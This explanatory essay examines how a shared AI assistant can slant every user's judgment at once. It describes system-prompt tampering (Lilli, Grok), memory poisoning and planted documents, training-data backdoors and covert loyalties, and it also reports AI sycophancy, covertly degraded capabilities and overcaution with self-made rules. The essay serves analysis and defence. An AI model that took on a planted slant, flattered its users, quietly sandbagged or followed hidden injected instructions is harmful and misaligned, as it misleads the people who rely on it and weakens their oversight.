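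Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. In their simulations, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking, but firms that shared an average of all the independent rankings did best. A shared system can therefore keep the benefits of independent judgments if it combines many of them, though they acknowledge that collecting those judgments may require too many resources to be practical.

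The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling concerns exploration, meaning trying uncertain options to learn about them. If a good option does badly early on by chance, people who share all their information may abandon it permanently. Groups that don't share information with each other are less likely to all give up on it. In a simulation of a thousand successive choices between two options, society identified the better one more often when people were split into more of these separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan answer that real platforms deliberately show some less certain options, and that people's varied tastes also produce some exploration.

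### From many firms to one

Several of these arguments depend on firms competing for something that only one of them can have. A candidate can take only one job, but all forty analysts can sign contracts with the same foundry until it runs out of capacity, so the second analyst doesn't have to look further down the list. The reassuring reply about exclusion therefore doesn't apply well to suppliers, and a supplier that the assistant underrates could lose the whole company's business.

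The 2021 result also applies less strongly here, because the analysts don't usually take good suppliers away from one another. It still applies when a company needs two different choices. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition, a committee filling two posts should hire its top candidate and then meet again to rank the rest, instead of taking the runner-up from the original list. A manufacturer choosing a main foundry and a backup could do the same.

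Market pressure is weaker inside a company. A rival firm can profit from finding a good candidate whom everyone else's algorithm has missed, but an analyst who contradicts the assistant may gain nothing and spend longer in meetings. Employees also don't always choose their tools, so the guarantee that Kleinberg and colleagues prove for firms that choose freely may not apply to them. A slanted assistant may also violate the guarantee's other assumption by regularly ranking a troubled foundry above a sound one.

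The worry about exploration applies here almost unchanged. If the assistant stops mentioning a small new foundry, nobody orders from it, and the company never gathers the delivery records that would show it was good.

One employee who notices a problem can also warn everyone else, an advantage that an average doesn't capture. If each of the forty analysts independently had a 90% chance of missing the lawsuit, the chance that all forty missed it would be about 1.5%. If they all relied on the same summary and it left the lawsuit out, the chance could be close to 100%. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) measure monoculture by this kind of joint failure, and note that many tries at an opportunity can amount to little more than one. They also distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors caused by chance in how a system learns. By analogy, asking the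 assistant again might help if it happened to leave out the lawsuit this time, but not if the court filing was never in its document store.

### The case for a common tool

Most of the analysts' judgments are never averaged. Each analyst decides on separate contracts, so the quality of each decision matters. Even the slanted assistant improves these decisions. An analyst who gives it half the weight cuts the standard deviation of their own error from 20 points to 10 but takes on a 5-point bias, for a typical error of about 11 points. The table compares this with the effect on the company's average.

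| Typical error, in percentage points | Without the assistant | With the slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst who consults it | 20 | 11 |
| Average of 1,000 analysts, independent errors | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Average of 1,000 analysts, errors correlated at 0.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

The assistant makes the average worse if the analysts' errors are independent, but better if those errors correlate at 0.2, because it dilutes the error that the analysts already share. It makes no difference at a correlation of about 0.05. This assumes that the assistant's slant is unrelated to the analysts' own shared error. If the analysts were already too optimistic about the foundry, an optimistic assistant would help less or do harm.

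People do share errors of this kind. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. An assistant without these biases could improve a whole company's decisions at once.

A single system is also easier to audit, though this helps only if somebody tests it. A company can put the same thousand test questions to its assistant every week, which would be impractical with a thousand employees. Correcting one instruction or document then changes the answers for everyone, whereas changing a thousand people's habits takes years. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when hiring outcomes depend on one algorithm.

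Average decisions can improve while the worst losses grow, because the bad decisions happen at the same time. In *The Flattening*, a student prize essay, Hatmi (2026) simulated a 200-person organization that adopted AI without safeguards. Average errors fell by 38%, but worst-case quarterly losses rose by 56%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI becomes less reliable in the same quarters the company faces a crisis, and Hatmi calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast". The direction of the result is still plausible, because a company can absorb one bad contract a year more easily than forty in the same month.

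### Research departments and search engines

Companies relied on shared sources long before they had AI assistants. If the manufacturer's research department wrote a flattering report on the foundry, all forty analysts might read it and make the same mistake. Whole industries have shared errors in this way too. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compare the similar credit-assessment methods that failed in the financial crisis to a single crop exposed to one bug.

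A research report has a named author an analyst can call, and everyone who opens it sees the same text. Reports also take time to write, so a small department can cover only the most important suppliers, and analysts investigate the rest themselves. An assistant can cover every supplier, which makes it more useful but also means a fault can affect more decisions.

A search engine covers as many topics as an assistant, and its ranking influences what everyone reads. But it traditionally returns a list of sources, so analysts who open different pages and weigh them differently keep some independence. Hedden and Raghavan also note that Google sometimes shows results it rates less highly, to learn whether they are better than expected. An assistant that reads the pages and writes a summary does much of the selecting and weighing for its users. It may also word each answer differently, so forty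 analysts can absorb the same slant from forty different texts, and a skeptical colleague has no single report to scrutinize.

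## How can a shared assistant be tampered with?

To slant what all forty analysts read about the foundry, an attacker has to change something they all use, such as the system prompt, the document store or the base model. Memory usually belongs to one person, but a false note in it can spread to others. In each case, the danger depends on who has access, how many people the change reaches, how long it lasts and what trace it leaves.

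### The system prompt

Besides the vendor and the employer, anyone who breaks into the place where a system prompt is stored can change it. The new wording applies to everyone whose assistant uses that prompt until somebody restores the old one. Whether the change leaves a trace depends on whether the company keeps earlier versions and records who edits the prompt.

The best-known example of an outsider reaching a company's prompts is the breach of Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant, which serves a staff of more than 43,000. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a startup that sells security testing, found a way into the database behind Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent began with no password or inside knowledge and had full access within two hours. Parts of Lilli's software didn't require a login, and one of them had a decades-old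 type of flaw that let an outsider send commands to the database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 of AI processing.

CodeWall says that the database exposed 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. It says the database also held Lilli's system prompts, which matter more for the analysts' problem, and that the agent could write to the database as well as read it. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, without changing the software, and subtly skewed the risk assessments that consultants gave their clients. CodeWall doesn't report changing any prompt, and says it did only what it needed to confirm the flaws.

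CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. CodeWall published its account on March 9. In a statement two days later, McKinsey (2026) confirmed that the vulnerability existed and said the company had fixed it within hours. McKinsey also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey didn't mention prompts in the statement or say whether an intruder could have written to the database, so it neither confirmed nor denied the claim that matters most here. Price told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about prompts, but Price has an interest in making the post look reliable.

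Outside commentators mostly believed the flaw was real but doubted some of the details. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, calls the vulnerability credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. He also says CodeWall blurs the records its agent could have reached with those it actually retrieved, and he questions whether two hours was enough. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, concludes that the public record supports the general shape of the incident but doesn't prove every count or step. CodeWall's own figures look inconsistent, since it lists 57,000 user accounts, which it describes as every employee on the platform, but says the firm has about 43,000 employees.

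Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) is less careful and refers to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's post mentions 95 "configs" across 12 types of model and separately claims that prompts could be rewritten. The difference matters because, if different parts of Lilli ran on different configurations, an attacker who wanted to mislead the whole firm might have had to change many of them.

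CodeWall also claims that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its settings. With good records, McKinsey could have found an edit quickly, but only if somebody had a reason to look. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw in a tool that had been running for more than two years.

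### Grok's altered prompt

In May 2025, someone tampered with the prompt for Grok, a widely used chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Grok answers questions from users of the social network X. For several hours on May 14, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player's salary.

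Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation, which came late the next day. According to xAI, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person, whom xAI didn't name, had bypassed its review process. The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

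The tampering may have affected more subjects than intended. On May 15, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt had reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording is weak because it comes from Grok itself. By May 21, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources, and xAI had published the prompts. If The Decoder is right, such side effects make tampering easier to catch, because an instruction about one subject can produce strange answers about another.

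The May change to Grok's prompt was easy to detect because it was crude. Users didn't need to know anything about South Africa to see that a question about a dog had received the wrong answer. Platformer expects later changes to be subtler and more relevant to what the user asked.

An earlier incident, from February 2025, is a better guide to what happens then. Somebody had changed Grok's prompt to stop it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. The change caused an omission, as in the foundry case, and affected only questions on that subject. X users found it anyway, and xAI reversed it and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. But those users had advantages that the analysts lack. Grok's earlier answers about the two men had made headlines, so people knew what it used to say, and many of them were asking about the same two men. An analyst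 who asks privately about a maker of pump housings has no such record to compare with the new answer.

The Decoder reports that Grok's replies about Musk and Trump stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction. In tests in April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may have been steering Grok in other ways, such as further training, but an ordinary model update might also explain it. Outsiders couldn't detect either by reading the published prompt.

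Nobody can work out from such incidents how common subtle tampering is. If a slant goes unnoticed, it never becomes an incident.

Some prompt tampering is done to advertise. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package called Haiou, which the security firm Check Point found in circulation. The package offers users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a way around the agent's restrictions. It also makes lasting changes to the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent inserts adverts for another company's AI service.

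### Memory

An outsider can change an assistant's memory without hacking it if a user submits the change by accident. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a pre-filled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

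Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers found more than 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and law. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making the buttons is marketed as a way to get assistants to cite a website more often.

These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants then changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several tricks that once worked on Copilot no longer did. Its most alarming example is hypothetical: a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on a tampered assistant's advice. Microsoft also sells the security software it suggests companies use to find the links.

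There is better evidence that false memories can affect a workplace assistant. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that the security company Varonis had used malicious links and planted memories to make Copilot leak sensitive data. Varonis didn't try to slant Copilot's advice. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

A planted memory can last until the user deletes it. Once somebody suspects one, it's fairly easy to confirm, because Copilot users can read their saved memories in the settings and a security team can search the company's email for the links. But few people check their settings without a reason, and Microsoft warns that users may not remember the click that caused the problem.

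Unless the employer uses pooled memory, a false note about the foundry at first misleads only one analyst, but it could spread. If that analyst posted the link in the team's chat, many others might click it, and each would get a private copy of the note. The misled analyst might also write a flattering review of the foundry and save it in the shared document store. The assistant could then retrieve the review for everyone, even after the analyst had deleted the original note. Both routes are plausible but conjectural.

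### Planted documents

Far more people can plant a document than can edit the system prompt, because the assistant may draw on suppliers' emails and the open web as well as employees' files.

Some planted documents contain instructions meant for the assistant. Microsoft warns that emails, web pages and shared files can carry hidden instructions, including ones to change the assistant's memory. It adds that an assistant that has learned to treat a website as reliable might also treat strangers' comments on that site as reliable. Other planted documents, such as an invented delivery record, would contain false information but no instructions. These may be harder to screen out, because software that looks for hidden instructions would not detect them.

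A planted document has to compete with the genuine ones. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, described Lilli's process to The Stack in 2025. The software searches the firm's documents by meaning and by keyword, ranks the passages it finds, checks their relevance, and writes an answer from the best ones with citations. A forged passage on a popular subject would have to outrank many genuine ones. But the store might hold only a dozen documents on a small foundry, so one forgery could shape every answer about it. All forty analysts would then get slanted answers about the foundry, while their answers about other suppliers would be unaffected.

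A forged document would keep affecting the assistant's answers until somebody removed it or newer documents outranked it. It would be easier to trace than most tampering because the file stays in the store, often with a date and a name attached, and the assistant may cite it. An analyst who opened the citation would still have to recognize that the document was false.

Hiding a true document would be harder to detect than adding a false one. D'Angelo notes that someone who can write to an assistant's database may be able to change what it retrieves by editing document labels. The assistant might then stop finding the lawsuit against the foundry. The court filing would still be in the store, and no analyst would see a suspicious citation. Lilli may not have been open to this kind of change. CodeWall says its agent found 3.68 million passages of McKinsey's documents, but describes them only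 as readable.

### Poisoned training data

A fault in the base model reaches every organization that uses it. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer then trains it to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Planting harmful text in the training data for either stage is called poisoning, and anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison the pretraining data.

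An attacker can plant a crude fault in a model with very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to plant a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models too difficult for most people to poison.

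Souly and colleagues planted triggers that made models produce gibberish and, in further tests, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. None of these faults was slanted advice. Nobody would believe gibberish about the foundry, and an analyst would have no reason to type the trigger phrase.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted a bias much closer to the foundry slant. They used invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product, such as HP printers over Epson's, or always gave the same wrong fact. The bias needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about that comparison. Models with up to 7 billion parameters still leaned toward the planted answer after post-training. But the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens (short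 pieces of text) in every trillion. At a hundredth of that rate, an attack that made models produce gibberish still had lasting effects, but the study didn't test product preferences at that level.

Planted text also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web archive. About 72% of simulated planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that remove poor material. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of attempts that succeed:

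0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try to poison roughly 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack without posting on real sites, and they tested one openly published set of filters, which may differ from those the big AI companies use.

They then trained small models on text that favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, 0.1%, their largest model preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training cut that 19-point difference to 2.6 points. In their smallest model, it cut the difference only from 18.6 points to 7.4. It is mildly reassuring that the larger model kept less of the slant, because commercial models are far larger still. Even the remaining 2.6 points may be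 partly chance, since doses ten and a hundred times smaller left about the same difference.

The two studies don't quite agree, because the slant in Zhang and colleagues' larger models survived post-training. The studies used different training methods and comparisons, so it's unclear which result would hold for a commercial model. Both measured preference by checking to which of two opposing sentences the model assigned a higher probability. Neither had people use the models to see whether the advice was slanted.

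It's also unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant a slant in a very large model. At the lowest dose, Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, not much more than the 420,000 that the gibberish experiment used in its 250 documents. That shifted the model's brand preference by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after. Commercial models are trained on far more text, and none of these studies tested whether the same small amount would still shift their preferences.

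Poisoning can also reverse a model's answer to a factual question. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested models that continued pretraining on text containing false statements, and found that their answers tended to flip abruptly from right to wrong instead of drifting. At the highest dose, a shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. The analysts would probably catch an abrupt change to a checkable fact more easily than a gradual change of emphasis.

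In at least one reported case, planted text influenced a major commercial model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model in 2025. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. This effect is also crude, but the case shows that one person working alone can influence a model from outside.

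Poisoning is slow, because the attacker has to wait for the vendor to train and release a model. The effect lasts as long as customers use that model, and perhaps longer if later models are trained on the same text. Poisoning is also hard to trace, because the vendor would have to find a few documents among billions, and the manufacturer can't inspect the training data at all.

### Covert loyalties

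Someone inside an AI company could target the tampering much more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoning post-training data usually takes inside access because most of it is private, and that an insider can study the filters and may face less scrutiny. An insider or a state might use that access to give a model a covert loyalty, meaning a tendency to advance the interests of a person, company or country while appearing to work normally.

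Lamerton and Roger (2026) demonstrated a crude form of such tampering in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small open models to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Screening the training data exposed some of the planted examples. The experiment does not show that a model can be loyal to a foundry and quietly soften every report about it.

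More sophisticated loyalties are still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that looks for its own opportunities to serve an attacker and adapts to avoid detection. In June 2026, they judged that models lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to do this, but might acquire them soon. Models have become more capable since, so the judgment may not hold for long. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a model with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor. Neither work reports a covert loyalty in a commercial model that companies use.

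Banerjee and Aarne think a broad political slant is the easiest kind of subversion to detect, because testers can repeatedly ask a model about sensitive subjects. A slant toward one supplier would be harder to detect, because few testers would think to ask about a product such as pump housings.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers, and insiders and terrorist groups considerably less likely. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. If the company has authorized an executive to slant the assistant's answers, this may not even count as tampering, though the answers would mislead the analysts just as much. They acknowledge that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in media companies.

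Ordinary criminals rank low on their list of likely attackers, because corrupting a model takes too much skill for the likely profit. The same reasoning applies to a foundry that wants a contract renewed, but it holds only for expensive attacks. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to tamper with people's assistants were ordinary businesses, and they tried it because it cost them almost nothing.

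### Reach and difficulty

The table lists the entry points from widest reach to narrowest. The difficulty ratings are rough judgments about producing a slant useful to the attacker, which is harder than producing a visible fault.

| Entry point | Reach | Difficulty | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, by an insider or state | Every customer of the model | Very high | Crude loyalty in small open models |
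| Pretraining data, by an outsider | Every customer of the model | High, with little control over the result | Brand preferences, which mostly faded in one study |
| System prompt | Everyone who uses that prompt | Low for an administrator, higher for an outsider | Grok's altered prompt; reported write access to Lilli's |
| Document store | Everyone who asks about the subject | Low for an employee or supplier | Microsoft's warning about hidden instructions |
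| Personal memory | Usually one employee | Low | More than 50 attempts, with unknown effect |

Attacks that affect more people are generally harder to carry out. The system prompt is the main exception, because one administrator with no special skill can change the answers for a whole company. It is probably the most dangerous entry point for a single employer, and the altered prompt at xAI shows that a review process doesn't always stop an insider. An attack on the base model could do more damage overall, but it would be poorly suited to deceiving one manufacturer about one supplier.

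The foundry would probably start with the documents. It can't access the manufacturer's system prompt, but it already sends the analysts emails, delivery reports and brochures, and it can make these as flattering as it likes.

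## How can an assistant change without an attacker?

Drift could make the assistant play down the foundry's problems without anyone intending it, and all forty analysts could still get the same slanted answer.

### Where drift comes from

A trained model stays the same until somebody changes it. The most obvious change is a new version, which doesn't always come with a new name. In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic has a stricter policy. It says it doesn't alter a released model's parameters without changing the version number, as Willison reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

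Some updates retrain the model on user feedback. If users click "thumbs up" on cheerful answers, the vendor may train the model to give more of them. Millions of people who have never bought industrial parts can then influence the answers the analysts read.

Answers can also change while the model stays the same. The vendor or the employer may edit the system prompt. A fault in the software that picks each word on the vendor's servers can make the answers worse. Where software chooses among several models, as in Copilot's auto mode, it may start sending supplier questions to a cheaper one.

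The document store changes every day, even when no one modifies the assistant. If someone moves the foundry's delivery records to a restricted folder, the assistant may have only the foundry's brochures to work from.

### An early comparison

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Both models are out of date, so the scores don't apply to current ones, but the comparison still shows how much an update can change a model.

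Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behavior, not the loss of ability that many people took it to prove. A model acquires its abilities in pretraining, and post-training affects which of them it displays. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also objected that the study marked code as a failure if GPT-4 had merely added text around it.

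The revised study addresses some of this criticism. The fall from 84% to 51% comes from a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version probably did well on it because most of the composites had small factors, which made them easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such composites out of their test. But the critics were right about the code. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's programs were correct 70% of the time in June, up from 52% in March.

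The prime-number result also looks largely like a change in behavior. Chen and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, and the June version of GPT-4 stopped doing so. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, even the March version scored only 60%.

The distinction makes little practical difference to an organization. If an analyst doesn't know to ask about the foundry's lawsuit, an assistant that can describe it but no longer mentions it is just as misleading as one that can't. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that the two problems can affect users in very similar ways, because methods built around the old behavior stop working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes learning to trust a model's behavior, which then changes "without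 you knowing".

An employer that tracks only an assistant's average score can also miss many changed answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 28% of its answers changed. Some of those changes were chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues measured chance variation on a survey of political and social opinions, where 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, compared with 3% to 7% when they ran the same version twice.

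### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI traces the fault to the way it scored answers during training. It has a model write many answers, rates them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to favor the ones that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

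OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, it knew something was wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News reported. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

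Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style. Users noticed quickly once the update was public, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) describes widespread complaints and mockery on social media.

OpenAI's tests missed the fault because none of the checks required for a launch measured flattery. Its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI let their approval outweigh the testers' doubts. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up clicks that had helped cause it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

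A flattering assistant would tell each of the forty analysts that they were right to trust or distrust the foundry, depending on what they already believed, so it wouldn't necessarily push them all in the same direction. But if most of them already leaned toward renewing the foundry's contracts, it would strengthen the error they shared.

### Claude's serving faults

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The models hadn't changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the faults to the systems that run the models.

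The first fault began on August 5, when software started sending some requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would handle much longer texts. At first it affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who got a bad answer and asked a follow-up question was likely to reach the same faulty server.

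The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other affected how Claude chooses each word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and software picks from the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding those words sometimes dropped the most likely one. Anthropic's engineers exposed this fault when they removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding it, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

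Some users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It fixed the faults between September 2 and 16, apart from some remaining work on Amazon's service. Willison notes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so vendors have some reason to doubt them and can more easily miss the genuine ones.

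Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The results also varied too much from run to run to reveal a small decline. Each fault had different symptoms on different systems, and Claude could fail on a question once and answer it correctly the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

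These faults are good evidence that an assistant can get worse for weeks before its vendor understands why. They are weaker evidence that an assistant can slant everyone's answers in the same direction, because a dropped word is as likely to hurt the foundry as to help it, and only some of the analysts would have received a bad answer on any given day.

### Three quiet changes and a plague of goblins

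In spring 2026, users again noticed a decline in quality before Anthropic could reproduce it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, that also affected two related products.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much the model thought by default, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It told users about the change and how to undo it, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints that the tool seemed less intelligent. The second change, on March 26, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning just once after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

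The third change is the most relevant to the analysts. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the line on April 20. An assistant with the same limit might omit the lawsuit from a report on the foundry to keep it short. Unlike a programmer whose code doesn't work, an analyst would get no error message about the omission.

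OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. When training this personality, OpenAI had unintentionally given high scores to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers that didn't use the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the models' own output as training material.

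Users had complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming. It found the cause only after releasing a later model, GPT-5.4, and retired the personality in March. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which developed the same habit.

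"Goblin" is an unusual word and easy to count. If a model had started overusing "minor delays" instead, OpenAI might not have thought to look for it. A reassuring tone could spread in the same way, since the mechanism isn't specific to goblins, but this is conjecture.

### Limits that users can't see

A vendor can also weaken answers on purpose without intending to mislead anyone about the facts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards against using the model to develop advanced AI. According to the model's technical documentation, quoted in Pearl (2026), *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by methods such as altering the prompt. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic quickly reversed the policy, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic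 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Requests that trigger the safeguards now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

These hidden limits are hard to classify. They were deliberate, unlike most drift, but they weren't tampering, because Anthropic had authorized them and published their existence. Someone who read only the answers would have had trouble telling a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake.

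Users made similar accusations in November, some saying that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. Pearl reports that Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied this and said some of the cases looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Arbus also said Anthropic had limited some of the AI research skills of the newer Fable 5.2 during training. The evidence on both sides is mostly social media posts, so it's hard for an outsider to judge which explanation fits a particular case.

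### How long faults last

For comparison, a ChatGPT outage in July lasted about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The table shows how much longer it took to deal with faults that left the service running.

| Fault | From change to fix | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outage, 2026 | 40 minutes | Error messages |
| Claude Code's 100-word limit, 2026 | 4 days | Slightly worse code |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | About 5 days | Gushing praise |
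| Claude's stray characters, 2025 | 8 days | Thai or Chinese in English answers |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days | Occasional weaker answers |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | About 4 months, and then they came back | Odd metaphors |

Obvious faults tend to disappear sooner, though not consistently. The 100-word limit lasted only four days because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints. The list also omits undiscovered faults.

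All of these faults were in products with huge numbers of users, who could compare their experiences online. If the manufacturer's own instructions or documents got worse, only its employees could notice.

### When drafts become sources

Fixing the assistant may not remove the errors it has already written into the company's documents. Suppose the assistant is faulty for a single week:

1. An analyst asks it for a review of the foundry. The draft mentions "minor delays" and leaves out the lawsuit.
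2. The analyst corrects a date and saves the review in the shared store, under the analyst's own name.
3. The retrieval software indexes the review alongside the delivery records and the court filing.
4. A second analyst asks whether the foundry is reliable. The review answers that question more directly than a table of delivery dates, so the assistant retrieves the review, repeats its wording and cites it.
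5. The second analyst copies the answer into a contract memo, which also goes into the store.

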